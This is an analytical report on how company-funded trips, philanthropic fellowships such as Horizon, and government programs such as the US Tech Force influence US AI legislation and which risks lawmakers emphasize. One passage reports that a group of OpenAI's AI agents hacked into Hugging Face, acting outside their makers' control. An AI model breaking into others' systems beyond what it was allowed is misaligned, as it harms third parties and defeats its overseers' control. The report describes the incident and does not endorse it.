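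These are mostly present harms, though the letter mentions loss of control once, in a list of things that worry the public. The letter also uses the adoption framing to argue for regulation. Companies often say that rules slow adoption, but the lawmakers thought a lack of rules could slow it too, warning that "widespread adoption may stall" if people don't trust AI.

Under the bills linked to the group, a company that developed an AI system would have to tell its customers about the training data and how it had built the system, according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. The customers would then have to assess the system in detail for bias. For example, an employer that bought software to rank job applicants would have to check whether it marked down older people or women.

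Both free-market and consumer groups objected to the bills. The R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center led the free-market opposition, and critics worried that the paperwork would slow innovation and keep new companies from using AI. Consumer groups thought the bills were too weak. The requirements did not apply where there was "sufficient human review", so an employer might avoid them by having one person approve whatever the software recommended. The bills also weakened people's ability to sue.

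Workday, which makes human resources software, endorsed the group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination involving one of its hiring tools. A law that required assessments, exempted systems with a human reviewer and made it harder to sue could have suited Workday well, which fits Ochigame's argument that large firms often prefer a moderate law to none. But an endorsement is weak evidence of who wrote the bills. Legislators worried about biased hiring software would have written something similar without Workday's help.

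### Why the Forum left

Opponents soon criticized the Forum, which had served as convener. On January 24, 2025, R Street's Adam Thierer publicly asked Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, about its role in promoting the legislation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accused the Forum of "hiding" its work on AI policy, and an op-ed drew attention to its government grants.

On February 25, Polonetsky announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group because misperceptions about it could damage the Forum's reputation as nonpartisan. He denied importing "European-style regulation" and said the government grants paid for other work. He also said the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had written with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Even if that is true, Capriglione sat on the working group's steering committee and could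 have picked up ideas there.

Polonetsky said he was "proud" that companies supplied most of the Forum's money. In the dispute over the Senate fellows, critics objected to company funding, but Polonetsky cited it as part of the Forum's defense because the Forum's critics suspected it of serving government regulators. He also defended the Forum, which convened a group on algorithmic discrimination, by writing that American companies should be "succeeding and winning against China" and that a common approach would avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. An organization that depends on companies and wants to stay welcome with both parties may find those two arguments the safest.

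By late March, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed his state's version of the bill. In Texas, Capriglione introduced a new bill on March 14 that dropped most of the original requirements, and the state enacted a version of it that June. Thierer welcomed both developments as a "pro-innovation" turn.

The working group did not keep discrimination off the agenda, if that was what its sponsors wanted. The lawmakers probably brought the subject with them. The Forum introduced them to each other and to experts, and made it easier to copy a bill from one state to the next. This can be a large effect, but the events of early 2025 suggest that it was fragile. A few weeks of criticism drove away the convener, and a veto stopped the bill in Virginia.

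### Three days in Austin

The ITI Institute took congressional aides to Austin, Texas, from May 26 to 28, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit whose parent is the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. It invited more than 70 aides who worked on technology for party leaders, relevant committees or their members. Twelve accepted and ten went, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), which House ethics rules require.

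The trip was called "Building the American Tech Stack", meaning everything from chips and data centers up to the apps that people use. The final agenda had nearly 17 hours of visits and talks, not counting time on buses:

| Hosts | Time |
|---|---|
| Chip companies and their suppliers: Samsung, AMD, Applied Materials | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Computing and networking companies: Google, Dell, Cisco | 4 hours 30 minutes |
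| ITI Institute dinner, with speakers from Nvidia, Zoom and ITI | 2 hours |
| An Amazon warehouse and a stadium with Schneider Electric's energy systems | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| University of Texas supercomputing and robotics centers | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| Round Rock Express, a minor-league baseball club that uses AI | 1 hour 20 minutes |

Competition was the most prominent framing. Google's session would show how its technology drives "U.S. economic leadership", and Cisco's would explain why the US needs secure infrastructure to keep its lead in AI. The institute also promised to show the "tangible, everyday benefits" of technology, which is closer to the adoption framing.

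The agenda did include some risks. Cisco covered the security of AI systems, Schneider Electric covered the strain that data centers put on the power grid, and Amazon's visit included worker safety and the effect of automation on jobs. Each company had a stake in how the problem it presented would be solved. The agenda listed no speaker from a union, a consumer group or a state government, and no session on discrimination, privacy or loss of control.

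A trip like this can still be useful, since few congressional aides have been inside a chip factory and someone who works on export controls probably should see one. A counsel to the House Energy and Commerce Committee told the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that the visit would teach him about "the uses of AI" and inform his work on legislation. The institute paid $1,774.31 for his travel, lodging and meals. It said that it alone paid for the trip and that the companies provided only briefings and site access, which would make the trip a very cheap way for a company to explain itself to Congress.

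### The draft bill a week later

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They meant to collect comments on it before introducing a bill.

The draft would require the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents, and hire licensed outside auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Violations of the transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day. Before an outside fellow did AI work for a federal agency, the fellow and the agency's head would also have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions".

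In return, the draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, so a rule for employers that use hiring software would probably survive. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that the boundary is unclear and that lawyers disagree about which laws would be blocked.

ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, had already urged President Trump and Congress to override state AI laws, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*. He praised the draft soon after its release. J.B. Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the draft would strip states of their power to respond to "real harms".

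*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported both reactions and connected the trip to the bill. The article was right about who paid and what the companies wanted, but the connection is weaker than its headline suggests. The institute invited two of Obernolte's aides and three who worked for supporters of the draft, two for Erin Houchin and one for Scott Peters, but none of them went. Nobody from the offices of the six members who released the draft was on the trip. Shaw also counted an aide to Valerie Foushee, a leader of the House Democrats' AI task force, among the travelers, but that aide had dropped out. Committee lawyers did go and could have helped with the text, but no public document shows that they did.

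The order of events also makes it unlikely that the trip put preemption in the draft:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Obernolte supports a proposed moratorium on state AI laws |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities |
| April 23, 2026 | A House member authorizes an Energy and Commerce lawyer to go on the Austin trip |
| May 26–28, 2026 | The trip |
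| June 2, 2026 | Date printed on the draft bill |
| June 4, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft |

Bullock wrote that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption and had then negotiated intensely with Trahan. Trahan said Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill. She had already faced "significant pushback" over preemption before the release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three days in Austin can't have caused a deal that politicians were already attacking. The wider argument was even older, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the draft as "reigniting a fight between states and the Trump administration".

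The draft's contents also suggest that the industry didn't write it. Its first and most demanding part is about catastrophic risk, which was missing from the Austin agenda. Shaw reported that ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary safety standards and limits on developers' liability, but the draft would make audits compulsory, a requirement the industry would presumably have left out. Groups representing industry opposed the draft, as did civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

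The date of the trip may not mean much either. It began the day after Memorial Day, when Congress is usually away and aides are free to travel. A trade association that knew a bill was coming might still have welcomed the timing. The timing does show that companies with a stake in a major AI bill had access, just before it appeared, to ten aides who could affect its progress. The aides spent most of three days with those companies, and the agenda gave no comparable time to opponents of preemption.

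An effect on the next stage is more plausible. One of the travelers was the legislative director for Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had led the House AI task force with Obernolte. Lieu had balked at the preemption terms before the draft came out, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. If he had changed his position afterward, that would have suggested the trip had an effect, but wouldn't have proved it.

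The Austin trip had no obvious influence by July 23, when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as sponsors the six members who had released the draft, without Lieu. The bill went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where three of the Austin travelers work. If the trip had any influence, it is more likely to appear in that committee's amendments than in the draft.

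## Which risks do philanthropic fellowships and grant programs emphasize?

Some foundations have spent heavily on catastrophic risks, which the company-funded courses and trips gave little attention. Others have funded work on present harms. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which began in 2017, focused on problems like biased algorithms and online falsehoods. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, received its first funding from a grantmaker concerned about AI threatening human survival.

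Horizon says it takes no position on which risks matter most. Critics have doubted this since 2023, and some also think that talk of catastrophe helps the leading AI companies. That second claim has become harder to defend, although Horizon's funder made an early investment in one of them, Anthropic, that has become worth billions of dollars.

### A fund for fairness and justice

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Its goal was for people to develop and use AI in ways that upheld "fairness, human autonomy, and justice". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million, and so did Luminate, a foundation created by Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The Knight Foundation added $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million.

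By 2022 the Initiative had given about $23 million to 39 grantees. Universities received 80% of the money, including $14.5 million for the MIT and Harvard centers that ran the Initiative. Most grantees did research, but several also taught officials. A Harvard forum on privacy, cybersecurity and AI drew people from 36 state attorneys general's offices over four meetings. A Harvard researcher also trained congressional staff to deal with manipulation on social media.

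The Miami Foundation, which managed the money, hired the consultancy Caribou Digital in 2021 to find out what the grants had achieved. Etulain, Barry and Horváth read more than 200 documents, held 30 interviews and surveyed 37 grantees, of whom eight replied. They found that 14 of the 39 grantees could give examples of informing officials or companies, and that 10 linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work.

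Four of those 10 grantees pointed to changes at companies, such as Amazon adopting a bias test from Oxford research. The other six pointed to governments, courts or international bodies. The evidence came mostly from the grantees, who had a reason to claim credit. But Etulain and colleagues thought the totals might be too low, because companies that take researchers' advice rarely tell them.

Advocacy groups received only about 5% of the money but account for two of the six public cases. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used its grant to hire a policy counsel, which it said enabled it to run a statewide campaign and win seven local bans on face surveillance. The evaluation's summary calls these a ban "in Massachusetts", but the state legislature had only commissioned a study.

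The ACLU grant complicates Ochigame's theory that talk of AI ethics helped companies avoid bans. The same fund sponsored the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, a kind of research that companies could accept, and also helped pay for a campaign against one of their products. Funding one salary at an advocacy group may have affected more laws than most of the Initiative's 250 publications did.

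### How Horizon works and who pays for it

Horizon started as a project inside Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that gives away most of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune. Remco Zwetsloot ran a trial fellowship there with about $2.9 million, then set up a separate nonprofit. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI.

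The fellowship begins with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. Fellows learn how Washington works, practice writing for policymakers and hear from guest speakers. They then look for a host. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that higher pay might attract people who would never stay on for a government salary.

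By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. Others went to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

The program has also grown quickly. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counted more than 50 placements and found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to the donors it advises, so its account is favorable. In July 2026, Horizon was advertising a network of more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University.

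Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of that. About 59% of the total came through donor-advised funds, accounts at charities that let donors recommend grants without appearing in the recipient's list of funders. Some of this money could also be Moskovitz's, or it could come from people who disagree with him.

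The yearly amounts are also hard to interpret. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon's 2023 revenue as $4.35 million, less than half the Good Ventures grant that Grantable lists for the same year, probably because Horizon and its donor recorded the grant in different accounting years.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon works independently of its donors and turns down anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome. This is a sensible rule, but a donor who cares about catastrophic risks could follow it and still expect that more AI experts in government would mean more people taking those risks seriously.

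### Does Horizon favor people who worry about catastrophe?

Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy, say they don't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". Bordelon found that Horizon's fellowship page no longer included this wording a year later.

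The same document said that the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Read as a whole, it welcomed people who shared the funder's concern but did not require fellows to share it. That is compatible with Horizon's denial, but it would also have led some readers to think the program was meant for them.

Where Horizon advertises may have more effect than any screening on which risks its fellows emphasize. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and many of its members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. A job board on its main website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". If many applicants come through that job board, the fellows will worry about catastrophe more than other technologists do, even if the selection is fair.

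Horizon's fellows don't all think alike. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some were skeptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Zwetsloot's examples of their work included checking AI tools for fairness, studying technology infrastructure in Africa and helping run a federal program for free home COVID tests.

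Horizon's public events seem to focus more on common Washington policy concerns than on extinction risk. In August 2026 it held a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also runs a fellowship for conservatives. The topics in Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* included research funding, competition with China, export controls, cybersecurity, jobs, free speech and protecting children online. Loss of human control was not on the list, although a session on national security could have covered it.

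That workshop was for people considering a career in AI policy, and the previous year's had only 42 participants. Many may have learned about catastrophic risks elsewhere. Even so, this list of topics is hard to reconcile with the idea that Horizon teaches one worldview, and the argument about who applies is still stronger.

### TechCongress and other programs

When reporters asked about Horizon, Zwetsloot and the funder's spokesman pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, also put technologists in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, eight with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee.

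| Subjects that TechCongress lists | With Democrats | With Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 5 fellows | None |
| Semiconductors, export controls or AI for national security | None | 3 fellows |
| Catastrophic risks, by name | None | None |

The split suggests that the office determines most of what a fellow works on. If TechCongress were pushing privacy, at least one fellow in a Republican office would probably have worked on it. Fellows may also have chosen offices that shared their interests, which would produce the same pattern.

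The descriptions are too short to rule out work on catastrophic risks. One Senate fellow covers "AI governance", for example, which could include them. But an office can evidently take up catastrophic risk without assigning it to its fellow. One of the 15 fellows covered consumer privacy for Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the 2026 draft bill on catastrophic risk.

TechCongress isn't a fully independent comparison, because Horizon has given TechCongress's foundation $240,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon has also given $150,000 to AAAS, which runs the Senate fellowships that AI companies helped fund. Horizon's largest listed gift, $544,000, went to the Federation of American Scientists. Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, a very different donor, had used the same organization for its fellowships.

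GovAI, a research group that studies how governments should handle AI, runs a three-month fellowship that prepares people for policy work but doesn't place them in a congressional office. According to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), fellows come from various professions and complete a research project with an expert supervisor.

GovAI is also a case where the two philanthropic camps overlap. Etulain and colleagues cite the British government's use of GovAI's work as one example of the fairness fund informing officials.

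### The 2023 dispute

The argument about Horizon became public in October 2023, when Congress was preparing to regulate AI. Each of Majority Leader Schumer's three closest allies on AI bills had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who wanted companies to get a license before working on advanced AI. His fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

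Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network's focus would draw lawmakers' attention away from biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and feared Congress would turn its attention to AI only once.

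A spokesman for RAND, where Horizon has placed fellows, replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts can do both, but a Senate office with one adviser and a few weeks to draft a bill is less able to. Venkatasubramanian's point about attention holds even for someone who takes catastrophic risks seriously.

The fellows' work only partly supports the critics' claims. At least two fellows attended the Senate's private AI Insight Forum in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy expected its fellows to help draft legislation. But an aide said the Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

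The critics were also objecting to Open Philanthropy's wider funding network. It had given over $15 million to RAND that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and $97 million since 2019 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank that has also hosted Horizon fellows. Venkatasubramanian compared the network to Schmidt's, calling it "the same playbook". A senator could get similar advice from a fellow, a RAND witness and a CSET report without knowing that Open Philanthropy had supported all three.

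David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly separate foundation. The comparison is fair as far as influence is concerned, though Open Philanthropy's policy aims were broader than AIPAC's. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it also funded groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe.

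### Would licensing have helped the leading companies?

Raji's most specific accusation was that a licensing law would "entrench" existing monopolies, because only a few companies could cope with the requirements. Her argument is a version of Stigler's theory of regulatory capture.

Some people in the network did support the proposal. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, whose founder's money had helped pay for the fairness fund. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients not to post it publicly online. RAND said the plan wasn't final and that donors had no influence on its recommendations.

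Levine, by contrast, argued that rules for the most powerful models would create costs for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for smaller companies, because those companies build less dangerous systems. He and Raji could both be right about different start-ups. One that makes small, specialized models might never need a license, while one trying to overtake OpenAI would need a license just as it became a serious competitor.

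The two companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licenses, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed them in June 2023, saying that licensing "looks like picking winners". The network therefore supported a policy that one of Anthropic's founders opposed, which is some evidence that it wasn't working for Anthropic.

Later bills moved away from the version Raji feared. Trahan and Obernolte's 2026 draft would license outside auditors rather than AI developers, and its safety requirements would apply only to the largest developers. This is closer to Levine's description, although the draft would also have helped those developers by blocking some state laws.

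### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Horizon's critics turned to export controls on AI chips. Many effective altruists and many national security hawks want to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner found Horizon's own profiles of two fellows who had worked on the issue, one "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other studying them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both got offers to stay in government.

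The article also drew attention to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defense bill. During the fellow's time there, Banks's office had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China.

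Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied that hosts decide what fellows do. Banks, a Republican, was already suspicious of China and probably didn't need an effective altruist to tell him about export controls.

The bill was also an odd way to serve the AI industry as a whole. It would have made foreign sales harder for Nvidia and might have helped American AI companies get chips sooner, though Altman and others had argued that American firms weren't short of chips. The 2023 complaint was that the network might protect AI companies from competitors, while the 2025 complaint was about a policy that could reduce a major American supplier's sales.

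Export controls show how easily two risk framings can lead to the same policy. A fellow worried about losing control of AI and a senator worried about losing to China could write an export-control bill together. The number of bills would therefore be weak evidence of which worry had persuaded anyone.

### The funder's stake in Anthropic

The case for a conflict of interest rests mostly on the founders' and funders' personal and financial links, which go back a decade.

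| Date | Link between the funder and an AI company |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Altman leads a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million for work on AI safety |
| 2021 | Moskovitz joins a $124 million investment in Anthropic |
| 2023 | An Open Philanthropy official is one of Anthropic's four board members |
| Early 2025 | Moskovitz and Tuna move their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit |
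| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic's shares start trading |

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Levine said in 2023 that the official on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees.

Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The couple partly kept that promise by moving their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit. Levine told the New York Times that they did this so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling the shares, according to the article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Levine declined to name the nonprofit.

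This makes personal greed an unlikely motive, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If the nonprofit still holds the shares and pays for AI policy work, it will have more to spend when Anthropic does well. Unless the nonprofit is named, outsiders can't tell whether any of the money reaches Horizon.

Moskovitz's public statements don't sound like attempts to protect an investment. As Anthropic went public, he said he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that the company and its competitors should slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

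Some of Coefficient Giving's grantees have also openly criticized Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, the news outlet where Irwin works. In October 2026, Transformer called an AI bill from Anthropic "weak" and said the bill undermined the company's claim to put safety first. Anthropic's critics can evidently keep the funder's support, at least when they ask for stronger safety rules.

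Critics who want a complete halt disagree. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Funders turn down applicants for many reasons, so the refusal proves little. But a network could sincerely worry about catastrophe and still prefer policies, such as testing and audits, that let its friends' company keep building. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down.

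The overlap could soon become much larger. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is up to 28 times the total Coefficient had directed by the time it changed its name. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

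Coefficient is a favorite of Anthropic executives and will probably be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It already accepts outside donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and it has admitted that AI safety funding is too concentrated in its hands. More donors would fix this only if they made their own funding decisions. If Anthropic's staff give their money to Coefficient, and Coefficient keeps supporting Horizon, they would be helping to pay for the people who advise Congress on Anthropic.

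### How the evidence on catastrophic risks has changed

In 2023 Venkatasubramanian asked what basis there was for claims about catastrophic AI and how likely they were to come true. These were fair questions at the time, since the claims depended heavily on predictions about systems that nobody had built.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irwin noted that only one bill in Congress, Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that Moran had introduced it about a month earlier. In this case at least, a lawmaker who worried about AI getting out of control was preparing for a real risk.

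The hack also shows how far Coefficient's network now extends. OpenAI brought in two organizations to investigate, and one of them, Redwood Research, has Coefficient's backing, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A skeptic might prefer an investigator from outside the movement that had predicted such incidents. But OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, even though it had a strong incentive to make its agents look safe.

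Some of the strongest warnings about AI now come from people who have worked at the companies developing it. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says advanced models are helping to build their successors so quickly that the company has chosen to go slower than it could.

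Some researchers have quit over warnings of catastrophe, which suggests that the warnings are not mainly a way to sell AI. Still, the warnings haven't hurt Anthropic with investors, who valued it at $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Investors may take a warning that AI is dangerously powerful mainly as a sign that it is powerful.

A hacked website is far less serious than mass casualties or human extinction, and the incident doesn't show how likely either is. But it is no longer accurate to call AI agents acting outside their makers' control "science fiction". The present harms Raji describes also continue. A lender can still turn someone down using a biased model, and the ability of AI agents to break into other companies' systems doesn't reduce that harm.

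## What do government-run programs do differently?

Governments also run technology fellowships, but paying fellows with public money only partly solves the problem of private donors. In the biggest American program, the US Tech Force, taxpayers cover the salaries, but technology companies help train the fellows, lend some of the managers and promise to consider the fellows for jobs afterward. Meta funds a British program in which government departments host the fellows.

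Governments also have views about which risks matter. The launch announcements for both programs were about using AI widely and quickly, and neither mentioned catastrophic risks or discrimination.

### From the Digital Corps to the Tech Force

The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, started in 2012, brings experienced technologists into federal agencies for limited terms. The US Digital Corps does the same for early-career technologists. The General Services Administration (GSA) hires the Corps' fellows and lends them to other agencies. When the first 40 fellows started, GSA (2022) said they would help shape a "more equitable, effective, and secure digital government".

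Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) reported that 71 fellows finished in July 2026. Some had improved search on a website where agencies look for approved cloud services, and others had led work on an organ transplant dashboard. This work is useful but unlikely to change which AI risks a department worries about.

As of May 2026, the Corps had not taken in a new class since President Trump returned to office. His administration started a much larger program, the Tech Force, in December 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* described a plan to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years. The agencies employ the recruits directly and pay them from their own budgets.

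| | US Digital Corps | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| First fellows started | June 2022 | Spring 2026 |
| Size | 71 in the largest graduating class | About 500 by November 2026, with a goal of 1,000 |
| Starting pay | $86,000 in Washington | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| After two years | Designed to lead to permanent government jobs | Partner companies have agreed to consider fellows for jobs |

### Adoption and the AI race

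OPM, the government's personnel agency, called American leadership in AI "the paramount national challenge of this generation" in its statement launching the Tech Force. A GSA official added that the program would help "fast-track AI adoption across the federal government". Here the government is the sponsor, and it uses the competition and adoption framings.

The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* noted that the Tech Force seemed to focus more on modernizing old systems than on evaluating the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. A Commerce Department center already does such evaluations. The institute argued that this work would also suit the Tech Force and might attract better applicants, because few people can do it outside government.

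The Digital Corps and the Tech Force both hire young engineers to fix government software. The stated reason for hiring them included equity under Biden and was mainly the AI race under Trump.

The government can also select for its own priorities more openly than a donor could. The Tech Force's website says the program has no political mission, but NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’* found that the applicant questionnaire included a question, required by OPM, about how applicants would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

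Critics of Horizon objected to a much milder sentence, in which its funder said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because a president is entitled to staff who will carry out his policies and voters can replace him, while nobody elected Dustin Moskovitz. But an applicant who thinks the government is adopting AI too fast would still struggle to answer the question.

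### What 500 engineers do

The program had received more than 35,000 applications by January 2026, and OPM hoped the first recruits could start by the end of March. Only 10 had started by May. The number rose to about 60 in June and "just about 500" by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

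Officials blamed slow onboarding and federal hiring's preference for veterans. One official was temporarily put on administrative leave for publicly complaining about that preference.

Nearly 20,000 technology employees left the government in 2025, many of them under pressure from the administration's cuts. That is about 40 departures for every Tech Force engineer now at work. Tech Force therefore partly replaces expertise that the government had already been paying for.

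Some fellows join existing units, but many work in separate Tech Force teams. OPM's first fellow had graduated from college the year before. In Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), Kupor said he planned to have more fellows look for signs of fraud in federal employees' health insurance. The Pentagon has its own recruiting track, called the War Force.

None of this involves writing rules for AI companies, so the Tech Force probably has less direct influence on AI policy than a few fellows in the right Senate offices. It could still affect policy indirectly, because its teams report to the head of an agency or someone the head appoints, and the agency's leaders may therefore hear about AI mainly from people whose job is to install it.

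### Managers who keep their company stock

OPM announced 29 partner companies at the launch, including all five that had helped pay for AAAS's Senate fellows. OPM later announced nine more, including Cisco and Scale AI. Anthropic was on neither list.

The partners offer technical training and events with their executives, and can nominate their employees for temporary government service. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told NOTUS that taking part was "relatively low cost" for companies dealing with a "very transactional" administration. The companies also want the administration's support for new data centers and for limits on AI regulation.

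The employees on loan are mostly engineering managers who will lead the younger recruits. OPM expected more than 100 of them, though only three or four were starting in May. Ordinary companies can't lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the Tech Force avoids this restriction by making the managers full government employees. They formally remain employed by their companies, on unpaid leave, and don't have to sell their shares.

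They can also keep receiving shares. Technology companies often promise employees stock that arrives in installments for as long as they stay employed there. An engineer promised 1,200 shares over three years, at 100 a quarter, would receive 400 shares from her company if she spent one of those years working in government.

Two federal laws bear on this arrangement. Section 209 of the criminal code bars outside pay for government work, and section 208 bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (March 2026) concluded that the shares don't, on their face, violate section 209, because the company awarded them for earlier work and the employee would keep receiving them while on leave for another reason. The department advised companies to make any discretionary stock awards before they nominate anyone,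 because an award made afterward could look like payment for government service.

The opinion settles much less about conflicts of interest, because the question left to the department was fairly easy. OPM had asked it to assume that the managers would stay out of any matter affecting their company and would work on separate technology projects, not in policymaking jobs.

Keeping them out of such matters may be hard in practice. A manager from a big cloud company could hardly help an agency plan its AI systems without dealing with products that her company or a competitor sells. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, as saying that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go". Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents public employees, asked whom such a person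 would be more loyal to.

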